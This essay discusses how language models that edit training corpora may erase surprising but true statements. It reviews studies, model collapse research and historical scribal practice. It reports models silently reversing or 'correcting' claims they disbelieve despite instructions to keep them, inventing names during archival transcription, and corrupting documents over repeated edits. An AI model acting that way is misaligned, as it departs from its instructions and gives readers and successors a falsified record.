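Silent reversals may be less common on ordinary web text. The researchers gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words each. The models often softened the claims but silently reversed them in only 2 of 4,592 responses. The researchers suggest that claims in informal posts are less forceful than those in the official-sounding documents.

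### Facts from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, used much shorter material. They reduced local facts from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia to bare data, such as the name of a battle, the word "date" and a year. They made false versions by swapping in other names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models then put the data into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers in Germany.

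Another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. On average, it scored sentences from false data only 0.049 points lower than sentences from true data, and sentences from fictional data 0.030 points lower. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on true data and 4.92 on false data.

A penalty of 0.049 would correspond to about one override in 80 sentences if every override lowered a score from 5 to 1, or one in 20 if each lowered it by only one point.

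The penalty depended heavily on which model judged the sentences. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings of the same sentences produced a penalty of 0.177, more than three times as large as Kimi K3's. On 108 held-out examples, Kimi K3 gave the same score as a human 71.3% of the time and DeepSeek 48.1%. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have reported a clear effect that was mostly the judge's bias. They thank the reviewers in their acknowledgements for motivating them to use a better judge.

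Even the better judge, Kimi K3, favoured true data. It scored true data 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, and false data 0.16 points higher. The difference, 0.19, is almost four times the penalty. The real penalty could therefore be zero, but we can't simply subtract the difference, because the annotated sample deliberately included many poor sentences.

A few overrides were obvious. When the researchers changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he hadn't been born yet.

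### Why the two studies disagree

The studies have no models in common, which may explain some of the difference. The type of content may also contribute, since Kochelka and colleagues used only neutral facts, but it can't explain the whole difference because Zahraei and colleagues found an average gap of 16.8 points on neutral material too.

The models also had much less knowledge of the Czech and Slovak facts. When the researchers asked them to classify the data as true, false or fictional, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A model with no information about a Slovak village has no basis for rejecting a statement that puts it in the wrong district. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found no gap where models had no firm belief.

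Kochelka and colleagues also grouped the sentences by how each model had classified the data. Large models scored 4.94 on data they had classified as true and 4.92 on data they had classified as false, so ignorance doesn't explain everything either. Medium-sized models did slightly better on data they had classified as false. Only small models did clearly worse on such data, scoring 3.44 compared with 3.88 on data they had classified as true.

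The tasks gave the models different amounts of freedom. Kochelka and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied data and to keep every value exactly. In their main prompt, Zahraei and colleagues asked only for a summary, and a stricter instruction closed most of the gap for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Turning a battle and a date into a sentence also requires fewer choices than condensing 264 words. When Zahraei and colleagues asked a specific question about each document instead of requesting a summary, the average gap on neutral material was 9.5 points for the open-weight models. Kochelka and colleagues also kept their models' reasoning off or low, which may have helped.

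The trouble with DeepSeek is a reason to check the judge in the first study too. Five people reviewed 100 of its verdicts on whether a summary was faithful, and their majority vote matched all 100. This makes an error rate above about 3% unlikely. Errors that rare couldn't produce the average gap of 16.8 points, though they could account for much of the smallest gap, 3.8 points.

A corpus editor works with long pages and often loose instructions, as in the first study, and many of the facts at risk are obscure, as in the second. Neither study specifically tests the most worrying combination, an obscure fact that contradicts a strong general expectation. For example, a chemist may report that one compound dissolves when all its relatives don't. An editor that has never seen the measurement would confidently predict the opposite from the related compounds. The closest case in the studies is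 Karel Kryl's album, whose date Llama 4 Scout rejected because of when he was born.

### From false claims to surprising truths

Most of the disbelieved claims in both studies are false. A model that refuses to repeat that the Sun orbits the Earth is a poor summariser, but its refusal doesn't deprive the successor of any truth about astronomy. Applying these results to surprising truths is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because an editor can't tell a true claim from a false one by its prior alone.

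Zahraei and colleagues deliberately gave both claims in a pair identical support, but in practice true claims often come with better evidence. A real page about an odd measurement might describe the instrument and the failed attempts to explain the result away, and a careful editor could take these details into account.

One of the false claims in the first study is that somebody has proved that P equals NP. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in May 2026. They could equally well have used the claim that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but that claim turned out to be true five months later.

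The nearest direct evidence comes from Claude Sonnet. It faithfully reported 99% of the agreeable claims, which it should have accepted, when it summarised without reasoning first, but only 42.4% when it reasoned first. The detailed figures imply that it faithfully reported only about 8% of the true statements of fact and mathematics.

Zahraei and colleagues say that the model also doubted claims that were correct but counterintuitive, though many of these claims aren't counterintuitive. For example, any calculus student can check that the second derivative of *x*<sup>5</sup> is 20*x*<sup>3</sup>. The document is strange because it announces that a large study by several institutions has confirmed this. The model often classified the documents as parodies or thought experiments, so it may have been reacting to the announcement rather than the mathematics. True claims could still be lost this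 way, since plenty of strange-looking web pages are right. But the result comes from one model and artificial documents, and a summary that calls a claim a parody still mentions it.

Models don't always object to statements they disbelieve. *Pushback in a Haystack (2026)* tested how seven models responded when a student or professor mentioned a false statement while asking for reading suggestions. The models objected in 65.3% of their responses. They objected more often when asked directly whether the statement was true, so they were letting through some errors they could recognise. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. If models editing a corpus behave similarly, they may keep a false statement from a respectable source and correct a true one from a single sailor.

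### Transcribing what is on the page

Unlike a summary, which requires some rewording, a transcription should change nothing. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested transcription on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which researchers use to investigate human rights abuses. The pages are mostly typewritten and survive as poor microfilm scans.

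The researchers compared conventional text-recognition programs with vision-language models, which take an image and generate text. If a model accepted free-form instructions, they told it to preserve the spelling, leave abbreviations unexpanded, invent nothing and mark unreadable passages.

The models were much better by the usual measure. Qwen 3.6, the best of them, got 1.72% of the characters wrong on a typical page, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best conventional program. But some models corrected the typists' spelling anyway, and did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected *avejas* but not *permamentes*, a misspelling of *permanentes* ("permanent"). *Avejas* is one letter away from both *abejas* ("bees") and *ovejas* ("sheep"), so even a spelling correction can require a guess about what the writer meant. DocTR didn't appear to correct spelling.

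DocTR got about a quarter of the words wrong on a typical page, compared with 5% for Qwen 3.6. But Qwen 3.6's plausible wrong words are often harder to spot than DocTR's misread letters.

The models also replaced some names of people and countries with different ones, usually where the scan was easy to read. In lists of names, they sometimes added people who weren't listed. A wrong surname changes only a few characters on a page, so it hardly affects the error rate, yet it could put the wrong person in a police report. Gardella and colleagues give examples but no rates, so we don't know how often this happens.

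Scholars of medieval manuscripts have the same problem with abbreviations. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that read the Latin abbreviation *dia* as *diaconus*, "deacon", where the text meant *diabolus*, "devil". Another system, trained to transcribe and standardise middle names on birth certificates, invented middle names for people who had none.

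Their remedy is to have one program transcribe the manuscript with its abbreviations intact and a second turn the transcription into readable text, so a scholar can tell which program made an error. Under their rules, the second program should leave an abbreviation alone if the context doesn't show what it stands for. In a medical text, "G. said" can safely become "Galen said", but in a charter, "S. of Paris" could be Stephen, Severinus or somebody else.

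Clérice and colleagues trained the second program on about 4.7 million pairs of passages, which they made by automatically matching manuscripts with printed editions. An edition may print a different word from the one in the manuscript, perhaps because its editor preferred another copy, and they acknowledge that some of their pairs contain such differences. A program that learns from enough of these differences could replace a manuscript's unusual reading with the one that modern editors usually print.

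### Correcting scanned text without the scan

People often use language models to correct the output of earlier recognition programs on old documents. *Post-correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models* (Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic test of this use, tested fourteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on material that included newspapers, Greek manuscripts and French radio programmes. It concluded that the models were "anything but efficient at this task".

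All these models came out between 2019 and 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do. But the models had only the faulty text and not the original page, a difficulty that a better model can't fully remove. Qwen2.5 had the same limitation when it refined the text of scanned documents for Qwen3.

The instructions can make this worse. In one of their prompts, Boros and colleagues told the model to correct the text's spelling and grammar. A nineteenth-century newspaper contains spellings that look wrong today, along with real misprints. A model that fixed them all would follow the prompt but produce a less accurate record of the newspaper.

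### Events after the cutoff

Editors may also disbelieve true statements about events after their knowledge cutoff. There is some evidence that models' knowledge becomes unreliable even before that point. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of" and counted an answer as current if it was correct when the model's training data ended.

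Models with only pretraining gave a current answer 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time. One likely reason is that people have had longer to write about older events online. After further training on example answers, the models declined to answer more than half the questions. An editor with only pretraining might replace last year's champion with an earlier one, even though the latest result was in its training data.

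Models also give unreliable dates for the end of their training data. According to *LLMLagBench (2025)*, Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, while the model gave April 2024. For Claude 3 Opus, the company's date was August 2023 and the model's was 2021. A developer could tell an editing model to leave alone any claim about events after its cutoff. If these two models used their own estimates, they would leave more claims alone than necessary, which is safer than leaving too few alone.

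*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters (2025)* mentions a model that denied knowing about any events from November 2023 onwards, which is different from denying that they happened. An editor that says it doesn't know about an election can keep the result as written, while one that insists there was no election will remove it. There seems to be no published measurement of how often models remove events while editing because they deny that the events happened.

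### The missing experiment

The most direct test would give a model a corpus to correct and count the true but unlikely statements that disappeared. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though a company may have run one privately. Existing studies don't measure that number because their models were told to report a source, though they sometimes corrected it anyway. A model told to correct a corpus might override far more, or it might do better if it has time to look for evidence before changing anything.

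Choosing the statements would be the hard part. Researchers can write hundreds of false claims like those in the two studies, but to collect obscure truths that a model rejects, they would have to check each one against evidence from outside the model.

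## How losses build up over generations and across copies

Until somebody runs that experiment, we don't know what share of surprising truths an editor removes in one pass. Suppose it is 5%. A surprising truth then has a 0.95 probability of surviving the first edit. If each successor edits the text its predecessor edited, the probability of surviving ten edits is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. If each editor instead starts from the original text, the probability that the tenth version contains the statement is still 0.95.

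| Chance of surviving one edit | After 5 successive edits | After 10 | After 20 | If every edit starts from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The multiplication assumes that each edit is an independent risk. An editor that judged the same sentence the same way each time would make all its removals in the first pass. But a successor has learned from text with fewer mentions of the statement, so it may assign the statement a lower probability than its predecessor did. If the chance of removal rose by five percentage points per generation, from 5% to 25%, the statement would survive five edits with a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.77 at a constant 5%.

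### A chain of learners with the same prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed a chain of this kind to help explain why the world's languages have so much in common. In their model, a learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them and then speaks to the next learner, who hears nobody else. All the learners use Bayes' rule and have the same prior.

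Some learners *sample*, meaning that if a hypothesis has a 30% probability after they have seen the evidence, they adopt it 30% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a long chain of such learners, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis converges to the prior. As long as there is some chance of error or ambiguity along the way, the first learner's evidence eventually makes no difference, because it enters the chain only once while the prior affects every step.

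The same mathematics applies when learners choose between an odd statement and a usual one. Suppose every learner gives the odd statement a prior probability of 10%. Each learner reads one report, settles on one of the two statements, and writes a report for the next learner. 5% of reports are wrong. The table shows how often each learner settles on the odd statement.

| Learner | If the first report was odd | If the first report was usual |
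|---|---|---|
| 1st | 68% | 0.6% |
| 2nd | 45% | 4% |
| 5th | 18% | 9% |
| 10th | 10.6% | 9.9% |

By the tenth learner, the original report has almost no influence on the outcome.

Other learners always pick the most likely hypothesis. In this example, a learner who reads the odd report gives the odd statement a 68% probability and so always accepts it. Only a reporting error can lead a learner to reject it, and the tenth learner still accepts it 69% of the time. But if the prior is 1% instead of 10%, the odd report raises the probability to only 16%, so the first learner and every later one reject the statement. Picking the most likely hypothesis therefore preserves moderately surprising statements better than sampling does, but eliminates very surprising ones immediately.

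It can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose two languages give the same evidence a fraction *s* of the time, and speakers make errors at a rate ε. As long as ε is lower than the prior of the less favoured language, learners who pick the likeliest end up with the favoured one with probability

(*s* + (1 − *s*)ε) / (*s* + 2(1 − *s*)ε)

The size of the prior doesn't appear in this formula. If *s* is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the favoured language ends at about 95%, whether the learners' prior for it is 60% or 90%. Samplers with a 60% prior would end at 60%. The results differ because learners who pick the most likely language always choose the favoured one when the evidence is ambiguous.

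Language models don't fit this account exactly, because a successor also trains on trillions of tokens that its predecessor didn't write, and it gets its expectations from text instead of starting with a fixed prior. But the difference between sampling and picking the most likely option also affects real models.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They used a common setting that cuts off the least likely words at each step, so the model often had only one word to choose from. They also trained on each answer twice. The model's accuracy on a separate test barely changed (from 57.3% to 56.7%), but the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different words, fell by 60% in four rounds. Among the 20%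 of test answers the model was most confident about, the share that were correct fell from 86.7% to 80%.

When the researchers sampled without the cutoff and trained on each answer only once, the entropy stayed flat. This result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the theory that when a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the average adjustment to its parameters is zero. An editor does the opposite of exact sampling when it replaces a strange word with the one it finds most likely.

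### Model collapse and its critics

*Model collapse* is the decline of models trained on other models' output. The best-known paper on it, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), argues that rare content disappears first.

Facts can disappear over generations even if no model treats them as false. Suppose one document in a million contains a certain fact. A model learns all the frequencies perfectly and writes a million new documents, which are all the next model learns from. On average, one of them contains the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none does, and then the fact can't return. If every later model does the same, the chance that the fact is gone after ten generations is 84%. That chance is 18% for a fact that starts with ten mentions, and negligible for one that starts with a hundred.

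Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every passage and trained the next model on the continuations. They generated these by searching for highly probable text, which is closer to picking the most likely continuation than to sampling. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text, and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

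Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a higher probability, but because errors had accumulated, they also produced some that the first model would never have produced. Real oddities were therefore disappearing from their training text while invented ones were being added, which makes the remaining surprising truths harder to recognise.

Critics objected that the original data remains available after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, later models got worse at predicting stories from the original collection. When each model's stories were added to the originals and all the earlier output, later models did as well as the first or better.

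A simple mathematical model shows why. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the generations add amounts proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Using more data isn't enough to limit the error. If each generation replaces everything with a larger set of purely synthetic data, the amounts are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

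However, keeping the originals didn't preserve everything. In one test, a face-generating model trained on the accumulated data still reproduced major differences such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The average error can therefore stay under control while rarer features disappear.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only an increase without limit. A model whose error rises slightly and then levels off has collapsed only by the first of these definitions.

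Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study of accumulating data, think catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice. But they expect models to lose some of the rare content in real data, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. This second prediction is the important one for surprising truths, and the two sides disagree least about it.

The debate in 2026 has mostly been about remedies. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and lists accumulating real data as one way to reduce it. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers believe a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse, though even then it couldn't preserve large numbers of obscure measurements.

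*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), a September news article, describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose method let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse. The same method and figure appear in an earlier preprint, *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers had noticed that models are unusually confident about text they wrote themselves. Their method, *truncated cross-entropy*, skips any token that the model already predicts with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on tokens that are harder to predict. They tested it over six stages as the share of human-written text fell from 100% to about 15%.

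This is roughly the reverse of perplexity filtering. It should help a successor learn the surprising truths that remain in its corpus, but it can't restore any that an editor has removed. It also places the same extra emphasis on surprising errors. When Sumit and colleagues tried it, their model's overall confidence stayed close to where it started, but the model did not become clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

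In most of these experiments, the models wrote new text instead of editing existing documents. A model that edits a document can copy a rare fact from it without having learned the fact, so the rates of loss may be very different.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors accumulate when models repeatedly edit a real document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every task has a second task that reverses it. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original.

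The researchers tested 19 models on ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and scored how much of each document stayed intact. A separate program for each field compared the contents, so writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g did not lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g did. The three best models lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%.

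The last column of this table shows the score each model would have had if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Prediction from the first round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The models did better than simple multiplication predicts. One likely reason is that the most fragile parts of a document break first, leaving sturdier material for later edits. In a longer test of four models, the damage was still growing after 100 edits, and GPT 5.4's score had fallen below 60%.

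About 80% of the total damage came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points, while many other round trips were nearly perfect. A developer who checked a few edits could easily see only good ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice.

Longer documents lost more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Four models' final scores were about six points lower on average when they could use tools to edit files and run code, which spared them from rewriting the whole document. Laban and colleagues used only a basic set of tools, and a better one might have helped.

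These results measure accumulated error. The tasks didn't require the model to judge whether the documents were true, so a model that lost a line of somebody's accounts need not have found it improbable. The benchmark doesn't measure how many surprising truths an editor would remove, but it does show that a model can badly damage a text over many edits without objecting to anything in it.

The scores are also probably out of date. The newest models tested were from early 2026, and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, while a version of GPT 4o from 16 months earlier scored 14.7%. Python code was already an exception, with 17 of the 19 models making almost no errors.

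### Many scribes or one editor

Texts survived centuries of careless and overconfident copying partly because scribes made different mistakes. If one scribe replaced a rare word, another copying the same manuscript might keep it. An editor model that processes a whole corpus applies the same prior to every copy of a statement, so it will often make the same decision about all of them.

Suppose five documents contain the statement, and an editor has a 50% chance of removing it from any one of them. If five editors decide independently, the chance that they remove it from all five is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If one fully consistent editor handles all five, the chance is 50%.

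Real editors fall somewhere in between. In the middle row below, the editor decides once per statement for half the statements, and separately for each copy of the rest.

| How the editor decides | Total loss with 1 copy | With 5 copies | With 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for each copy | 50% | 3% | About 0.0001% |
| Consistently for half the statements | 50% | 27% | 25% |
| Consistently for all statements | 50% | 50% | 50% |

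Extra copies protect very well against independent errors, but they can't reduce the loss in the middle row below 25%. Counting deletions wouldn't reveal the problem, because in every row the editor removes the statement from half of the documents on average.

Consistent editing also removes evidence that something is missing. The copyists of the *Life of Saint Alexis* replaced the lost word for "spouse" in different ways, and those differences revealed it. A single editor would probably have made the same replacement in every copy. Five manuscripts that descend from one lost copy are evidence only of what that copy contained. Likewise, five web pages that agree after the same model has corrected them may provide no more evidence than one.

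The contrast has limits. Scribes shared a language, a religion and a tendency to simplify, so they were not fully independent. A model is also not fully consistent. It may accept a statement on a page that explains the evidence and reject the same statement on a page that doesn't, and random sampling can change its decision. In the Uruguayan archive, Qwen 3.6 corrected one misspelling and left another alone. There seems to be no published measurement of how often an editor model makes the same decision about separate mentions of one surprising truth.

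Developers could divide the work among several editor models. Hodel and West (2025) tested a related idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, so that each learned from a different part. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round.

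A single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from. But it got worse quickly, and over ten rounds a group of four had the best average. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Adding 10% of the original text in each round also helped, but less than using several models.

That is encouraging, but the models had only about 125 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well they predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, not whether they retained rare facts. Using several editors also protects a statement only if the editors disagree about it. Commercial models are trained on much of the same web text, and Zahraei and colleagues found that all 22 versions they tested were less faithful to claims that contradicted common knowledge, so models from five companies might all reject the same odd measurement.

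### What a successor picks up from its editor

An editor can pass on its expectations through the visible content of the text it edits. Suppose that 10 of 100 pages about a chemical compound report an odd measurement, and the editor, taking the odd value for an error, changes eight of them to the usual one. The successor is then trained on two pages with the odd value and 98 with the usual one. If the developer makes the successor the next editor, it will probably rate the remaining two as more likely to be errors than the first editor did.

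Models may also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the experimenters told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on them. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

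An inspector reading the numbers would have found nothing about cats. Later researchers traced the effect to places where the teacher's preference changed which number it chose. The effect disappeared when they left those numbers out of training. If something similar happened in a corpus, a successor could acquire an editor's leanings even from pages where the editor had changed no facts.

Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than the original study had, but it was fragile. Most of their experiments used LoRA, a lightweight method that leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and weaker with fewer or more. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

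It also depended on the system prompt the student saw. One student learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that began by identifying the student as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When tested without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

Developers normally adjust all of a model's parameters during pretraining, so these results make it less likely that a successor would pick up hidden traits from an edited corpus. The results don't rule it out, because Nief and colleagues briefly fine-tuned existing models on 10,000 examples, while a successor learns from trillions of tokens. The traits they tested were also preferences, mainly for animals, and a factual belief, such as an editor's belief that a compound doesn't dissolve, might spread more easily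 or not at all.

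## Recording the editor's doubts and changes instead of overwriting

Losses build up over generations because each editor receives only the text that the last one left. Some manuscript editors avoided this by recording their doubts and leaving the doubtful words unchanged. Their methods didn't always work, and developers can learn as much from the failures as from the successes.

### Marks beside suspect lines

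In the second century BCE Aristarchus, who ran the library at Alexandria, edited the poems of Homer. He suspected that other people had added some of the lines. He didn't delete these lines but drew a dash next to them, called an *obelos* ("spit"). Schironi (2017), in *Tautologies and Transpositions*, describes his most common signs:

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| — | This line is suspect |
| ※ | This line also occurs elsewhere, and it fits here |
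| ※— | This line is Homer's but belongs elsewhere |
| > | Something here needs explaining |
| >: | Aristarchus disagrees with his predecessor Zenodotus |

He gave his explanations in a separate commentary.

In the second book of the *Iliad*, Agamemnon tests his army by telling it to go home, and Odysseus has to stop the men from leaving. He speaks gently to the lords and harshly to the common soldiers, telling the soldiers that "the rule of many is not good". Aristarchus thought this remark suited the lords better, since they were the ones who might want more power. He put dots beside the three lines that contain it and another sign where he thought they belonged. He also marked five lines of the speech to the lords as suspect because they seemed unlikely to make anyone obey.

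All eight lines are still in their old places in the best-known manuscript, the tenth-century Venetus A, so a reader who thinks Odysseus might well lecture ordinary soldiers about kingship can ignore the signs. According to an ancient note on a speech by Hector in Book 8, Zenodotus left out three lines that Aristarchus only marked as a possible repetition. We can still read them because other copies kept them.

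The signs in Hector's speech also show how a mark can go wrong. They are supposed to identify two groups of lines that say the same thing, but in one group Hector predicts that Diomedes will fall wounded, and in the other he wishes he were immortal. The three lines just before the two groups do resemble the prediction about Diomedes, so Schironi accepts an earlier scholar's proposal that the signs belong three lines higher. If that is right, the signs shifted at some point and have marked the wrong lines as doubtful ever since.

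Aristarchus's explanations survived less well than his signs. By the first century BCE, the scholar Aristonicus was writing a treatise on what the signs meant. *Aristarchus' Work in Progress* (Schironi, 2015) explains that Aristarchus's own work on Homer has not survived directly. Mostly fragments remain, in later notes that go back to a fifth- or sixth-century CE compilation of work by Aristonicus and three other scholars. Papyrus copies of Homer contain little of this scholarship, presumably because most of their owners just wanted to read the poem.

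### Written one way and read another

The Masoretes were the scribes who standardized the text of the Hebrew Bible between the sixth and tenth centuries CE. According to *What's the Masorah for?* (Marcus, 2018), they held the text so sacred that they didn't change it even when they thought it was incorrect. When tradition required readers to say a different word from the written one, the Masoretes left the written word (*ketiv*) in place and put the spoken word (*qere*) in the margin.

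In Judges 17:2, for example, a man addresses his mother with *atti*, an old form of "you", and the margin has the ordinary form, *att*. If a copyist had made this change in the text, a typical trivialisation, the older form would have disappeared. Because the Masoretes put the ordinary form in the margin, readers could say it aloud while scribes went on copying the old one.

Scholars still disagree about where the marginal words came from. Some think scribes compared manuscripts and noted the differences, while others think readers were correcting apparent mistakes. Many of the marginal words also occur in ancient translations, and at least seven occur in the text of an Isaiah scroll found near the Dead Sea, so some are much older than the Masoretes. But the margin normally gives no source or reason for the word, so scholars have to argue about each case separately.

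The Masoretes also counted every word and noted how often particular forms and phrases occurred. If a note gives 22 occurrences of a phrase and a scribe's new copy has only 21, the scribe has lost or altered one. Longer notes above and below the text identify the verses, so he can find out which.

The most common number in these notes is one, which means that a form occurs nowhere else in the Bible. Beiler, in *Transmitting the Old Testament*, imagines a scribe who has written an unusual but correct word and wants later readers to know that it isn't a mistake. He can put a dot by the word and a short comment in the margin. A corpus editor could do the same for a surprising truth that has already been checked, so that the next editor doesn't change it.

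The counts contain errors too. The Leningrad Codex, a complete Hebrew Bible from 1008, has a note beside Genesis 44:15 that gives 62 occurrences of "he said to them". Marcus, in *The Masorah of Biblia Hebraica Quinta (BHQ)*, says the number should be 22, the count given elsewhere in the same codex and in another old manuscript. A scribe who trusted the first note would have searched for 40 occurrences that don't exist. Another note on the same verse describes a phrase as unique, although it also occurs ten verses earlier.

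The newest edition of the codex prints these notes exactly as they stand and corrects them in a commentary. The previous edition rearranged and supplemented them, so its readers couldn't see which notes were in the manuscript.

The Masoretes wrote their notes in Aramaic so they wouldn't get mixed up with the Hebrew text. Students who made notes in copies of the Talmud had no such safeguard, because the Talmud is in a mixture of Hebrew and Aramaic.

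### How notes got into the Talmud

Rabbeinu Tam, the French rabbi who pointed out that students don't correct the Talmud to make it harder, suspected that many sentences in it had begun as notes. One passage quotes a long ruling about unclean liquids where a short one would do. He thought that the Talmud had originally quoted the short one, that students had copied the long one into the margin as a cross-reference, and that scribes had then put it in the text. *Textual Variants and Textual Criticism in the Works of Rabbenu Tam* (Reiner, 2020) reports that one surviving manuscript has the short ruling.

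Another addition affected the law. Most medieval authorities held that even a trace of leavened grain makes food forbidden at Passover, and the Talmud's ruling includes the words "in any amount". Rabbeinu Tam argued that somebody had added these words from a later legal compilation, so he permitted mixtures less than one-sixtieth leaven. His ruling caused a major controversy.

Even so, he didn't think anyone should erase such words. In the introduction to his *Sefer ha-Yashar*, from the 1140s, he argued that scholars should propose corrections in their commentaries and leave the text of the Talmud alone. His grandfather Rashi, the most famous commentator on the Talmud, had mostly done so, but Rashi's pupils moved his suggestions into the text. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Jacob ben Meïr Tam* quotes Rabbeinu Tam's complaint that his brother Samuel made twenty corrections for every one of Rashi's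 and erased the old readings.

Rashi did correct one section of his own copy. When a correspondent later asked him about a passage there, he could no longer tell what it had originally said. He looked at a page of notes he had copied from his teacher's book and found a blank space. He didn't know whether the book had been blank there or whether he had left the gap himself because he hadn't understood the words, so he had to ask the correspondent to check the teacher's book.

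Other correctors at least wrote "this is our reading" before a change. Rabbeinu Tam accused a colleague, Meshullam of Melun, of omitting even that: "you do not indicate your emendations, and others rely on you". Meshullam answered that he had never erased anything from a book. Reiner says in passing that Rabbeinu Tam used the bans of Rabbeinu Gershom, a leading German rabbi from around 1000, against people who completely erased the old text. Reiner doesn't quote the bans or say that they appear in the introduction to *Sefer ha-Yashar*.

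Several earlier historians thought Rabbeinu Tam broke his own rule, since medieval sources often report that he deleted words from his books. Reiner's answer depends heavily on a description by Rabbeinu Tam's nephew, who had seen one of these books. Rabbeinu Tam had put "horns" around a phrase he rejected, like brackets, and the phrase was still legible. Reiner thinks Rabbeinu Tam always did something like this. That may be right, and in at least one of the reported deletions the original words were still visible. But Reiner admits we can't know how Rabbeinu Tam made most of the changes.

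Rabbeinu Tam made his rule because he thought that if a passage in the Talmud seemed empty, the fault was probably the reader's, and he hoped later generations would understand what his own could not.

Modern editors solve the problem with a *critical apparatus*, a list at the foot of the page that gives the readings they rejected and the manuscripts that have them. In the *Iliad*, after Odysseus tells the soldiers to have one king, a few manuscripts add a line about the king's sceptre. One recent editor leaves the line out and records it in the apparatus, while another prints it in brackets, so readers of either edition can see the line and disagree with the editor.

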